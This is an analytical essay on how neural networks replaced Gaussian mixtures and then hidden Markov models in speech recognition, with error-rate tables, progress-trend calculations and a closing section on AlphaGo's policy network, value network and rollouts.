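Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton started with the small problem of identifying individual speech sounds, or phones, in a collection of recordings called TIMIT. They trained their networks in two stages. In the first, called *pretraining*, each layer in turn learned to model the patterns in the layer below, without any labels. Then they adjusted the whole network to predict the states.

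In the results Hinton and colleagues collected, a six-layer network got 22.4% of phones wrong with pretraining and 23.4% without. Earlier methods had got between 24.4% and 27.3% wrong. But at about the same time, Tara Sainath and colleagues applied the best techniques from large recognisers to TIMIT, and their Gaussian mixtures got only 21.7% wrong, fewer than the network.

The networks overtook the mixtures when the researchers removed a hand-engineered step. The standard features include a step that makes the numbers roughly independent of each other, because mixtures can't handle correlated inputs without a lot of computation. Networks can, and an eight-layer network given the features from before that step had an error rate of 20.7%. The step was left over from the mixture system, like the correction rule in the digit-reading example. Hinton and colleagues warn that gains on TIMIT often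 fail to carry over to larger tasks.

In 2011, Dahl and colleagues published results on a larger task, spoken queries from Bing's mobile search, which included music, background talk, accents and hesitations. They trained on 24 hours of speech and tested on 12,758 utterances, counting a query as correct only if every word was right. Mixtures trained to fit the data got 60.4% of the queries right, and mixtures trained to minimise phone errors got 63.8%. The hybrid got 69.6%, which is 23.2% fewer errors than the first and 16.0% fewer than the second.

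The baseline was reasonably strong. Mixture models trained on 2,100 hours of speech, nearly ninety times as much, had reached only 62.9%, although they used the simpler training method and transcripts that were about 90% accurate.

Dahl and colleagues also compared designs on a separate development set, where the better mixtures scored 65.5%. A three-layer network that predicted states of single sounds, as most earlier hybrids had done, scored 64.2%. The same network scored 69.6% when it predicted the merged triphone states of the old recogniser. With those states, a network with one hidden layer and no pretraining scored 68.0%, and going from one layer to five added only about two points. On this task, the largest gain came from training the network to predict the states that engineers had built for the mixtures.

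### The Switchboard experiment

Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers, was an older and better-known test. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) took a recogniser trained on 309 hours of Switchboard and replaced its mixtures with a network that had seven hidden layers and 9,304 output states. Both versions used the same language model. Hinton and colleagues give the results stage by stage for the Switchboard part of NIST's 2000 test and for a second test from 2003.

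| Acoustic model | Parameters in use (millions) | Word error rate, 2000 test | Word error rate, 2003 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 29.4 | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Network, 1 hidden layer | 43.6 | 26.0% | 29.4% |
| With 5 neighbouring slices on each side | 45.1 | 22.4% | 25.7% |
| With 7 hidden layers | 45.1 | 17.1% | 19.6% |
| With updated state labels | 45.1 | 16.4% | 18.6% |
| With many connections removed | 15.2 | 16.1% | 18.5% |
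| Mixtures, 2,000 hours, adapted to speakers, several passes | 102.4 | 17.1% | 18.6% |

The simplest version of the swap made the recogniser worse. Giving the network neighbouring slices of audio as well made it slightly better than the mixtures, and adding layers then brought the largest gain. The extra layers didn't help by making the network larger, because the one-layer and seven-layer networks had the same number of parameters. Overall, errors fell by about a third on both tests.

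Pretraining, which at first looked like the crucial discovery, made a difference of less than one percentage point on Switchboard. Hinton and colleagues conclude in hindsight that most of the improvement came from using neighbouring slices and the merged triphone states. Their conclusion covers several tasks, so it doesn't conflict with the large effect of depth on Switchboard. The researchers had the right system for a while before they knew which of its new features mattered.

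Because the language model, training speech and test stayed fixed, Seide and colleagues could attribute the gain to the acoustic model with some confidence.

The size of the gain was less consistent. On the other large tasks that Hinton and colleagues report, error reductions ranged from 7% for broadcast news and 9% for YouTube videos to 23% for Google's voice input. Engineers had already adapted the broadcast news and YouTube baselines to each speaker, which may have left less room for improvement.

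IBM's broadcast-news experiments support this explanation. In a tandem version, with 50 hours of training speech, the researchers compared mixtures that received features from a network with mixtures that received only the usual ones. They did so after each stage of their standard recipe:

| Stage of the recipe | Usual features | Network features | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features adapted to the speaker | 24.8% | 20.6% | 4.2 |
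| Features trained to reduce errors | 20.7% | 19.0% | 1.7 |
| Mixtures trained to reduce errors | 19.6% | 18.1% | 1.5 |
| Mixtures adapted to the speaker | 18.8% | 17.5% | 1.3 |

The neural network cut errors by 4.2 points at the start of the recipe but by only 1.3 at the end, because the later hand-designed stages did some of the same work. An ablation therefore measures a part's contribution to one particular system, and both figures can be correct for the same network.

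### The size of the step

To measure the Switchboard gain as a jump, we need the earlier rate of progress on the same test. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) gives the word error rate of Cambridge's March 2000 system as 19.3% on the Switchboard part. *CU-HTK April 2002 Switchboard system* (Woodland, Evermann and colleagues, 2002) reports 18.3% for Cambridge's 2001 system, on what appear to be the same conversations. That is a fall of one point in a year, or about 5% relative. Two results are weak evidence of a trend, but the pace was similar on an older test, where Hain, Woodland and colleagues (2000) report an 11% relative reduction between their 1998 and 2000 systems, or nearly 6% a year.

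The swap took the same recogniser from 23.6% to 16.1%. If its performance with mixtures is the trend value, the jump is

(23.6 − 16.1) / 1.0 = 7.5 years

and on a logarithmic scale it is 7.2 years. Neither figure reaches the ten years at which AI Impacts starts to take note, but for a change to one component this is a lot. Seide (2013), in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, called it arguably the largest gain from any single technology in the field, by which time the reduction on Switchboard had passed 40%. Hinton and colleagues gave that title to the algorithm for training hidden Markov models, which arrived nearly four decades before their paper.

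However, AI Impacts compares a new result with the trend in the *best* results, and by this measure there was no jump in 2011. The 23.6% result was far from the best. The elaborate mixture system in the last row of the Switchboard table got 17.1%, so the hybrid improved on it by one point, or about a year of progress at the old rate. The hybrid was also behind the old trend. If the error rate had fallen by one point a year from 18.3% in 2001, it would have reached 8.3% by 2011, and if it had fallen by a constant percentage each year, it would have reached about 10.7%.

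Both calculations are correct. The first measures the network's effect on a given recogniser, and the second measures its immediate effect on the record. The record moved so little because the mixture system used for comparison had nearly seven times as much speech, adapted to speakers and made several passes over each recording. The hybrid did about as well without these advantages. If 17.1% was roughly the best that mixtures had managed by then, engineered progress had slowed to perhaps an eighth of a point a year, and even a one-point gain would equal about eight years of progress at that pace.

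The record error rate then began to fall quickly, as engineers gave the hybrids the advantages that the best mixture systems had. Saon and colleagues report that several laboratories were easily reaching 12–14% with much simpler systems than before. In 2015, IBM reached 8.0% with a system that combined several kinds of network trained on nearly 2,000 hours of speech. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) reports 5.5% for its successor. By these figures, errors fell by about 16% a year from 2011 to 2015 and 17% a year from 2015 to 2017, roughly three times the pace of 2000.

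Part of this came from better language models rather than the acoustic network. IBM ranked them as its most important improvement in 2015, and they cut the error rate from 9.3% to 8.0%. Some of these language models were also neural, so engineers were replacing a second component while the acoustic network continued to improve.

A sceptic could also start the trend in 1995, when a good recogniser had an error rate of 43%, according to Saon and colleagues. If that figure is comparable with the one from 2000, errors fell by 15% a year in between, the networks restored an earlier pace of progress, and the step of 2011 was worth only two or three years. But the 1995 test may have been harder or easier than the one in 2000, and the choice of test greatly affects Switchboard results. The same Cambridge system had an error rate of 18.3% on the first collection of calls and 31.9% on the second.

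The differences between laboratories were also large compared with a year of progress. In NIST (2000), the official results of the March evaluation, Cambridge had an error rate of 25.4% on the full test and the next laboratory had 29.0%, a lead of more than two years at the pace of that time. Without Cambridge, the best result in the evaluation would have been 29.0%.

The evidence best supports the view that the hybrid changed how fast results improved more than it changed their level. This resembles the crossing curves, except that the new method was crude only in lacking the old one's add-ons. It didn't have to go through a long period of inferior results on the large tasks, because it could be put into a recogniser that already worked.

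### What the network took from the old recogniser

The running hybrid kept the merged states, the dictionary, the language model, the decoder and hand-designed features. On Switchboard, these features were the usual spectral numbers after the same kind of transformation that Cambridge had used for its mixtures. Dahl and colleagues considered this reuse an advantage because a laboratory could build a hybrid with few changes to its existing system, and any improvement to the states would also benefit the network.

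The training labels also came from the old recogniser. For the voice-input experiment, Google used its full mixture system to align about 5,870 hours of speech. The prior in the score came from counting the states in such an alignment, so the conversion formula also depended on the mixtures.

Networks trained on better labels were more accurate. In the Bing experiments, a five-layer network scored 70.3% on the development set with labels from the simpler mixtures and 70.7% with labels from the better ones. Dahl and colleagues then used the hybrid to align the speech and retrained the network on the new labels, which raised the score to 71.7%. Updated labels also cut the Switchboard error rate by almost a percentage point. The mixtures were needed to produce the first labels, but the network could soon produce better ones.

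Neural networks replaced Gaussian mixtures in the running recogniser in a single step, but the change in training was still incomplete five years later. IBM's 2015 system still used a mixture model of 300,000 Gaussians to align its training speech, and Saon and colleagues listed a strong mixture baseline among the reasons for their success. Fritz and Burshtein (2017) note in *Simplified End-to-End MMI Training and Voting for ASR* that a leading method from 2016 also needed a mixture model. They trained a network without one, while keeping the dictionary and a standard decoder. Their best single model got 5.5% of words wrong on a standard test of read newspaper text, compared with 2.9% for the 2016 method, which also adapted to speakers.

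The borrowed parts also had settings that suited the mixtures. With mixtures, IBM had seen no benefit from more than about 10,000 states, because each state needed enough speech to fit its own bell curves. A network shares most of its parameters between states, and IBM's did best with 32,000, though the gain over 16,000 was only 0.3 points. Some of the feature processing also became less useful. *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription* (Seide, Li and colleagues, 2011) examined the transformations that engineers had developed for mixtures. Hinton and colleagues cite evidence that such transformations, including the correction for vocal tract length, help shallow networks more than deep ones, presumably because the lower layers of a deep network learn something similar.

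Swapping one component doesn't show how much a complete redesign would have gained. In each experiment on Switchboard or Bing, the network classified speech into states that people had defined, and its output then passed through a dictionary that people had written. Retuning the states and simplifying the features brought small further gains. A recogniser trained as one network might gain more, or it might lose knowledge that was still useful, and experiments that keep the dictionary can't show which.

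## Hybrid and fully learned speech recognisers compared

The hybrids of 2011 relied on an older recogniser to match each slice of a recording to a sound. Three newer designs learn this matching during training.

### Three designs and what each one removes

*Connectionist temporal classification*, or CTC, adds one label to the alphabet, a blank that stands for no letter. For every slice, the network gives a probability to each letter and to the blank. To turn a labelling of the slices into text, CTC merges repeated labels and then deletes the blanks.

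Suppose a recording has three slices and the transcript is "at". Writing the blank as a dash, five labellings give this text: aat, att, –at, a–t and at–. Suppose also that the network gives these probabilities:

| Slice | a | t | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The labelling a–t has probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.144. The other four have 0.108, 0.108, 0.054 and 0.054, so the text "at" has a total probability of 0.468. Training increases this total without specifying which labelling should supply it. (In a word like "letter", a blank must come between the two t's, or they would merge into one.)

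CTC therefore removes the slice-by-slice training labels, and with them the Gaussian mixtures and the merged triphone states. It still benefits greatly from a separate language model, because its formula treats each slice's label as independent of the others once the sound is known. It is also closer to earlier systems than it looks, since, as Hadian, Sameti and colleagues point out in *End-to-end speech recognition using lattice-free MMI*, CTC is itself a hidden Markov model whose transition probabilities and priors are all uniform and fixed.

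The *transducer* adds a second network, which takes the letters output so far as input, and a third, which combines the outputs of the second network and the network for the sound. At each step the model outputs either a letter or a blank, and a blank moves it to the next slice. For example, it can output "at" over three slices as a, blank, blank, t, blank. It needs neither a dictionary nor a separate language model, though engineers often add a language model anyway. Text and sound still advance together, and because the model can work from the sound heard so far, it can output words while someone is still speaking.

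*Attention-based encoder-decoders* drop that rule as well. An encoder network turns the whole recording into a series of vectors. To predict each letter, a decoder network computes a weight for every vector, takes the weighted average, and combines it with the letters already output. Nothing in the design makes the weights move from left to right, so the model has to learn from examples that speech and text run in the same order. Chorowski, Bahdanau and colleagues (2014), in *End-to-end Continuous Speech Recognition using Attention-based Recurrent NN*, replaced the hidden Markov model in this way and got phoneme error rates on TIMIT comparable with those of the best older systems.

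This freedom has drawbacks. The basic version can't start transcribing until the speaker has finished. *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (Li, 2021) reports that most developers also train the encoder with CTC at the same time, which improves the alignment and makes training converge much better. This restores some of the ordering rule that the design had removed.

### Comparisons up to 2019

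*EESEN* (Miao, Gowayyed and Metze, 2015) trained a CTC network on about 80 hours of newspaper text read aloud. The network had a word error rate of 7.87%, compared with 7.14% for a hybrid with slightly more parameters and the same kind of language model. Its decoding was 3.2 times faster because the search handled 72 labels instead of 3,421 states.

The paper calls EESEN end-to-end, but the system used a pronunciation dictionary and a separate language model. With the dictionary but no language model, its word error rate was 26.92%. A version that output letters, and so needed only spellings, had a word error rate of 9.07%, which fell to 7.34% after the researchers enlarged the vocabulary and retrained the language model. EESEN removed the long training procedure, with a small loss of accuracy.

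Attention models started much further behind. *Improved training of end-to-end attention models for speech recognition* (2018) compares systems trained on 300 hours of Switchboard telephone calls. On the easier part of the test, the best attention model of 2016 without an outside language model had an error rate of 26.8%. A 2017 model reached 23.1% and the paper's own reached 13.1%, while a hybrid with a neural language model was at 8.3%. *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* (2017) described fully learned systems as generally still worse than the best hybrids, but said it was easy to predict that hidden Markov models would be the next part to be dropped.

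Hybrids still had a large lead in May 2019. Lüscher, Beck and colleagues (2019), in *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech*, built both kinds of system for LibriSpeech, a collection of 960 hours of audiobooks with an easier "clean" test and a harder "other" test. The hybrid made 15% fewer errors than the attention model on "clean" and 40% fewer on "other". Both were the best published results for their kind of system. The gap was wider with only 100 hours of training speech, though there the hybrid used an outside language model and the attention model didn't.

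### How much was due to text and data

A small German experiment shows how much an outside language model can affect error rates. Bayerl and Riedhammer (2019), in *A Comparison of Hybrid and End-to-End Models for Syllable Recognition*, trained both kinds of recogniser on 46 hours of conversations about appointments and travel. The hybrid got 10.0% of syllables wrong, and the best CTC network with the same 2,825 syllables got 29.8% wrong. But the hybrid had a language model that used the three previous syllables, while the network had none. The hybrid's error rate rose to 35.2% when it was given only the frequency of each syllable, and to 58.7% with no language information.

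So the network was better than a hybrid deprived of its language model, and the hybrid's whole advantage came from a component that the researchers could have added to the network's output too. They said as much in their conclusion. (The network may have picked up some knowledge of syllable order from the transcripts, so the comparison without a language model isn't entirely even either.)

The amount of available text also differs between tests. The transcripts of LibriSpeech, a set of audiobooks, contain about 10 million words, but its language models can train on 800 million words of other text. For Switchboard, a set of telephone calls, *Improved training of end-to-end attention models for speech recognition* used about 27 million words, including 3 million from the transcripts. A system that learns only from transcribed speech therefore leaves far more text unused on LibriSpeech than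 on Switchboard.

Training on more speech helps the fully learned systems more than the hybrids. *Toward Cross-Domain Speech Recognition with End-to-End Models* (Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel, 2020) reports on recognisers trained on telephone calls, lectures, audiobooks and broadcast news, first on each domain separately and then on all 1,282 hours together. The table shows word error rates for the paper's hybrid and for an attention model that outputs whole words.

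| Test | Hybrid, own domain | Hybrid, mixed speech | Hybrid, mixed speech, one language model | Attention, own domain | Attention, mixed speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 18.3% | 18.3% | 19.2% | 22.4% | 18.5% |
| Lectures | 10.5% | 9.6% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 10.6% |
| Audiobooks | 5.9% | 5.8% | 8.4% | 11.2% | 8.5% |
| Broadcast news | 12.8% | 11.6% | 11.8% | 23.9% | 11.9% |

Mixing the data cut the attention model's errors by 17% to 50%, and the hybrid's by at most 9%. The researchers interpret this as better generalisation, and they may be right, but the mixed set was also three to nine times larger than any single domain, so the extra data could explain the result. Telling the two explanations apart would require adding the same number of hours from within one domain.

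The hybrid was still ahead on all four tests when it had a language model suited to each. With a single language model for all four, it was behind on two tests and ahead by a tenth of a point on the other two. On recorded Skype calls, which neither system had trained on, the hybrid's error rate ranged from 24.2% to 30.2% depending on the language model. A version of the attention model that also identifies the domain had an error rate between 23.3% and 23.8%. A user therefore had good reason to choose the hybrid only if they knew the domain in advance.

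Data augmentation, which makes altered copies of the training speech, also narrowed the gap. Prabhavalkar and colleagues attribute a marked improvement in fully learned systems on LibriSpeech and Switchboard in mid-2019 to SpecAugment, which hides random bands of time and frequency in the training audio. SpecAugment helped hybrids too, so when a fully learned system trained with it is compared with a hybrid trained without it, some of the difference comes from the augmentation rather than the design. Synthetic speech considerably improved attention models that had little training data and did little for hybrids, but the attention models still didn't catch up.

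The hidden Markov model was not responsible for all the complexity of the old training procedure. Hadian and colleagues trained a network with hidden Markov states in a single stage, with no Gaussian mixtures, initial alignment or decision tree. On 300 hours of Switchboard, with letters as the units and a neural language model, it had an error rate of 9.3% (10.2% without augmentation), compared with 14.0% for an earlier CTC system. With 2,000 hours, the figures were 8.0% and 10.2%. But their system still relied on a word list for information that a transducer could by then learn from speech. Without the list, their system had an error rate of 12.0% even with an outside language model, while a transducer trained on the 2,000 hours got 8.5% without one.

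### The order reverses

In January 2020, *Single headed attention based sequence-to-sequence model for state-of-the-art results on Switchboard* reported an attention model that beat the best hybrids after training on only 300 hours of speech, with no pronunciation dictionary and no hidden Markov states. The same design also beat the best published combinations of several systems trained on 2,000 hours. This was less than two years after the comparison in which an attention model made over 50% more errors than a hybrid.

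By early 2023, according to Prabhavalkar and colleagues, the lowest error rate with 300 hours of training data was 5.4% for a fully learned system and 6.6% for a hybrid. On LibriSpeech, the best hybrids had error rates of about 2.3% on the "clean" test set and 4.9% on the "other" test set, while the best fully learned systems reached 1.8% and 3.7%.

Companies had much more speech to train on. In *Developing RNN-T Models Surpassing High-Performance Hybrid Models with Customization Capability*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2020) trained models on 65,000 hours of speech at Microsoft and tested them on 1.8 million words from 13 kinds of use. Their best hybrid had an error rate of 9.34%, and their best transducer had 8.88%. They favoured a transducer that waited for less of the upcoming audio. After a great deal of work, it reached 9.05%, a 3% relative reduction from the hybrid, with a shorter delay.

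The transducer's training also drew on the older method. A middle-sized version had an error rate of 10.55% when it started from random weights. When the researchers first trained its encoder on word timings, the rate fell to 9.33%, almost exactly that of the hybrid. Conventional recognisers produce such timings, and the Microsoft team used a hybrid to get the reference timings for measuring delay. Nguyen and colleagues similarly started their attention model from a network that had also learned to predict 8,000 phoneme states of the old kind. Neither finished recogniser had a hidden Markov model, but both were trained with the states or timings of the older kind of system.

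Dropping the hidden Markov model may not be what improved accuracy. In *Investigating the Effect of Label Topology and Training Criterion on ASR Performance* (2024), Raissi, Lüscher and colleagues compared a transducer with a modernised hybrid, giving both the same type of encoder, sound features, phoneme labels, augmentation and language model. The hybrid had an error rate of 6.9% on LibriSpeech's harder test, against 7.1% for the transducer, and 11.4% on Switchboard's 2000 test, against 12.5%. The LibriSpeech difference is well within the margin of error reported for the development set. Both systems also used a pronunciation dictionary, and not needing one is among the transducer's main advantages. Still, the hidden Markov model did not visibly reduce accuracy in this comparison.

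### The switch in products

Products needed more than accuracy. *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* says a main advantage of its hybrid system was that it could transcribe speech as it arrived, which its attention-based system couldn't do. Li adds that attention models handle long recordings badly, and uses this to explain why companies mostly chose transducers while academic researchers favoured attention.

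Google's change is the best documented. *Streaming End-to-end Speech Recognition For Mobile Devices* (He, Sainath and colleagues, 2018) reported a transducer for phones that was faster and more accurate than a conventional model in a number of test categories. The conventional model already used CTC, so Google had changed at least one part before it replaced the whole system. According to Prabhavalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked on these systems, the first transducer in a Google product came with the Pixel 4 phone in 2019. An attention model rescored the transducer's candidates, and a separate component raised the scores of phrases likely in the user's context, which was critical for accuracy. Improved versions followed on the Pixel 5 in 2020 and the Pixel 6 in 2021.

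Meanwhile, conventional recognisers remained in use on servers. *A Streaming On-Device End-to-End Model Surpassing Server-Side Conventional Model Quality and Latency* (2020) explains that transducers that had to respond quickly had lagged behind Google's server system. The two-stage model on the phone now made fewer errors than that system and responded faster. Google was therefore probably running both kinds for at least part of 2019 and 2020, and which one a user got depended on the phone they had bought. By 2021 the phone version was significantly better than an 80-gigabyte model in the cloud.

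LAIX, a smaller company, was moving to a fully learned recogniser at about the same time. *Attention-based Transducer for Online Speech Recognition* (2020) describes a transducer, trained on over 10,000 hours of speech, that made 5.5% fewer errors than a hybrid and was about to go into the company's language-teaching product.

Microsoft was slower to replace hybrids, or at least less public about it. In its 2020 paper, it said only that transducers might replace them. A year later Li, who led that work, wrote that hybrids were still used in a large proportion of commercial systems because engineers had spent decades adapting them to practical requirements.

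Adding new vocabulary is one such requirement. With a hybrid, engineers can train a new language model on text from, say, a hospital, and add the missing words to the dictionary. A transducer has no separate language model or dictionary to update. Li, Zhao and colleagues tried several ways to adapt a transducer to a new domain, where its error rate was 14.75%. Adding an external language model lowered this only to 14.51%. They then used a speech synthesiser to turn the new text into audio and trained the transducer on it. Training the whole model this way raised the error rate to 19.72%, apparently because the encoder adapted to the synthetic voices. Retraining only the parts that deal with text lowered it to 13.69%. This took about 3,000 hours of synthetic audio, whereas a hybrid can be adapted using only the text.

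Writers at the time disagreed about how far the change had gone. *Integrating Text Inputs For Training and Adapting RNN Transducer ASR Models* (2022) calls fully learned models the de facto approach, but Prabhavalkar and colleagues wrote in 2023 that these models dominated academic debate and not yet commercial use. They can both be right if researchers switched before companies did. Raissi and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of the field for a general consensus that most recognisers would have completely abandoned hidden Markov models by 2025. If that was right, the change took about fourteen years from the Switchboard hybrid of 2011. But the survey reports researchers' expectations, and confirming them would require a count of the systems in service in 2025 or 2026.

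The case for keeping hybrids is strongest where transcribed speech is scarce, where the vocabulary changes often, or where users need to know exactly when each sound occurred. Bayerl and Riedhammer mention keyword search and speech therapy, in which a therapist may need to know how long individual syllables last. *End-to-End Training of a Neural HMM with Label and Transition Probabilities* (2023) found that learning the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model gave better timings but slightly worse transcripts. Hybrids could therefore remain in use for timing long after they are no longer used for transcription.

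### A crossing with little effect on the record

On Switchboard with 300 hours of training speech, the best fully learned result known by early 2023 had 18% fewer errors than the best hybrid. Errors on the same test fell by about 17% a year from 2015 to 2017, so the gap is roughly one year of progress at that pace. This comparison is loose because the earlier systems trained on far more speech. The lowest error rate did not drop sharply at the second handover, from hybrid to fully learned systems, and it had barely moved at the first in 2011.

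The fully learned systems improved faster. The error rate of attention models fell from 26.8% to 23.1% in the year to 2017, and then to 13.1% in 2018. Compared with a trend set by the previous year's gain, the last step is 1.7 years ahead on the raw scale and 2.8 years ahead on a logarithmic one. A trend based on two points is unreliable, and even this lead is well short of ten years. The pattern fits crossing curves much better than a threshold below which precursors were useless, because the fully learned systems worked badly, then tolerably, then slightly better than the hybrids. The 2017 prediction about hidden Markov models suggests that anyone who followed these systems' results while they were still losing could see the crossing coming.

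This picture may be too neat. Researchers have more incentive to publish when a new design wins, and they choose which system to compare it with. EESEN gave the hybrid the original dictionary instead of the expanded one in the hybrid's standard recipe, which made the comparison fairer on one point but may have left the hybrid below its best. EESEN also stated, citing its software repository, that newer CTC models already outperformed existing hybrids on large sets such as Switchboard. Published attention models were far behind at the time. After 2020 the bias may have worked differently, because most researchers had moved to fully learned systems and few were left to give hybrids the latest encoders. The 6.6% may therefore partly reflect neglect. The matched test of 2024 is consistent with this, although it came from a group with a long record of building hybrids, and one of its members had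 led the 2019 comparison that favoured them.

The tests also came to use more training speech. The 2015 comparison used about 80 hours, the Switchboard ones usually 300, LibriSpeech 960 and Microsoft's 65,000. Fully learned systems gain more from additional speech, so some of their apparent progress came from the larger collections. Tests that kept to 80 hours would have shown them overtaking hybrids later, and tests with Microsoft's data might have shown it earlier. Outsiders also cannot repeat the private tests, and the 3% advantage at Microsoft is small enough that a different mix of uses could have reversed it.

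## Removing the hand-made parts of AlphaGo

Speech engineers in many laboratories took many years to drop the old parts of their recognisers. In Go, one company, DeepMind, built a hybrid, measured how much each part contributed, and built a successor without most of the hand-made parts, all within about two years.

Go players take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 × 19 board. A player captures a group of connected stones by filling the last empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board than the opponent. A typical position allows about 250 moves, and a single extra stone can decide whether a large group survives, so programmers never managed to write a good evaluation function for Go. Their best programs instead used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which judges a position by quickly playing out the rest of the game many times and averaging the results. Each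 of these quick games is called a *rollout*. Hand-made patterns and statistics from expert games helped pick sensible moves in the rollouts and steer the search.

### Networks that predicted expert moves

Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a 12-layer network to predict the next move in games between people on KGS, an online Go server. On positions it hadn't seen, the network's first choice was the move actually played 55% of the time. Strong Go programs had managed 35% and 39%. Aja Huang, one of the researchers and an amateur 6 dan, got 52% on a random sample. (Amateur ranks rise from 30 kyu to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan to 7 dan.)

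The researchers then let the network play without any search, making its first choice each time. It won 97% of its games against GnuGo, an older program. Against two Monte Carlo programs with 10,000 rollouts per move, it won 47% of its games against Pachi and 23% against Fuego. When Pachi had 100,000 rollouts per move, the network won 11%.

In 2008, a network with one hidden layer had already matched the best Go move predictors of the time, with 34.6% accuracy, but it couldn't play at any reasonable level. Maddison and colleagues' results with networks of different sizes suggest why. As accuracy rose in fairly even steps, the win rate against GnuGo rose much faster. A network that predicted 37.5% of moves correctly won 3% of its games, one at 48% won 62%, and the largest, at 55%, won 97%.

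*Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes a similar network, trained at Facebook to predict the next three moves instead of one. This and other changes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, but the best version won 73% of its games against Pachi with 100,000 rollouts. It ranked 3 dan on KGS without search. With Monte Carlo search added, it reached 5 dan, which Tian and Zhu considered on a par with the best programs other than AlphaGo.

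These networks still took hand-made features as input. Engineers supplied the board as a stack of *planes*, each a 19 × 19 grid with one number per point. Some planes showed the stones, and others showed things that people had chosen to compute, such as how many liberties a group had or how many stones a move would capture. Maddison and colleagues used 36 planes. Tian and Zhu used 25, and left out every feature that required playing a move ahead to see its result. In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014), removing the liberties from the input of a medium-sized network lowered its accuracy from 36.8% to 35.7%. Tian and Zhu's results suggest that even a point or two of accuracy can matter.

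### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo's first published version beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none in October 2015. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes three learned parts inside a hand-designed search.

The *policy network* rates the possible moves. Like the networks of 2014, it was trained to predict human moves. DeepMind then trained a copy to win games against earlier versions of itself. This copy beat the original in more than 80% of games, but AlphaGo played better when the original guided its search, presumably because human players consider a wider range of promising moves.

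The *value network* estimates who will win from a given position. When the researchers trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because consecutive positions in one game are nearly identical and share the same winner. So they generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each.

The third part chooses moves in the rollouts. It takes two millionths of a second per move, compared with three thousandths for the policy network, but predicts human moves only 24% of the time. Its weights come from training, but people chose its inputs, which are small patterns of stones around the candidate move and around the opponent's last move, plus a few features that encode common-sense rules.

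AlphaGo's policy network takes 48 planes as input. Twelve encode the positions of the stones, a constant, and how long ago each stone was played. Most of the rest count liberties, captures and stones that a move would put in danger, and two concern ladders.

In a *ladder*, the attacker threatens to take a stone's last liberty. The defender extends the stone and now has two liberties, the attacker fills one of them, and this repeats one step further on. The stones form a diagonal staircase across the board until they reach the edge, where the defender runs out of room. If another of the defender's stones already lies in the path, the defender connects to it and escapes, so a stone in one corner can decide a fight in the opposite corner.

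Ordinary code can read a ladder with little computation because nearly every move is forced. This is harder for AlphaGo's policy network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods. Its first layer covers two points in each direction and each of the next eleven extends that by one point, so the network's rating of a move can depend only on stones up to 13 points away. The ladder planes give the network the code's result.

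The search proceeds in simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + u(a), where u(a) = c × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the policy network's rating of the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant, set to 5 for the match against Fan Hui. The second term is larger for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried.

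Suppose only two moves are plausible, and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has P = 0.7, 80 visits and an average of 0.20, so its total is 0.20 + 5 × 0.7 × 10/81 = 0.632. Move B has P = 0.3, 20 visits and an average of −0.05, so its total is −0.05 + 5 × 0.3 × 10/21 = 0.664. The search tries B next, although B has the lower average so far.

When the simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways and mixes the answers:

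V = (1 − λ)v + λz

Here v is the value network's estimate and z is the result of one rollout. With λ = 0.5, the setting AlphaGo used, an estimate of +0.30 and a lost rollout give 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.35. This lowers B's average to −0.064. B's total falls to 0.621, partly because of the extra visit, and A's rises slightly to 0.634. The next simulation therefore goes to A. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

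### What the parts of the hybrid were worth

Silver, Huang and colleagues ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with different parts missing. Each version had five seconds per move on a single machine. Versions without the policy network used a simpler formula based on hand-made patterns instead.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
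| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, no search | 1,517 |
| Rollouts only | 1,457 |

The strongest earlier program, Crazy Stone, had a rating of 1,929 in the same company's tests.

Adding the policy network to rollouts alone brings 959 points, and then adding the value network brings another 474. In the opposite order, the value network brings 620 points and the policy network 813. Each network helped a great deal without the other, so no bottleneck had to be removed before either could help. The staircase model predicts clear gains from separate swaps like these, though these gains are unusually large.

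The rollouts were still very useful. Removing them lowered AlphaGo's Elo rating by 713 points, nearly as much as removing the policy network. Silver, Huang and colleagues suggest that the two ways of judging a position complemented each other because the value network approximated the results of games between strong players, while the rollouts gave exact results of games between weak ones.

These Elo ratings are rough. The version without the value network was rated 239 points above the version without rollouts, which should mean a score of about 80% in games between them, but it scored only 61%. A single Elo number can't capture that a program may be particularly good or bad against a specific opponent.

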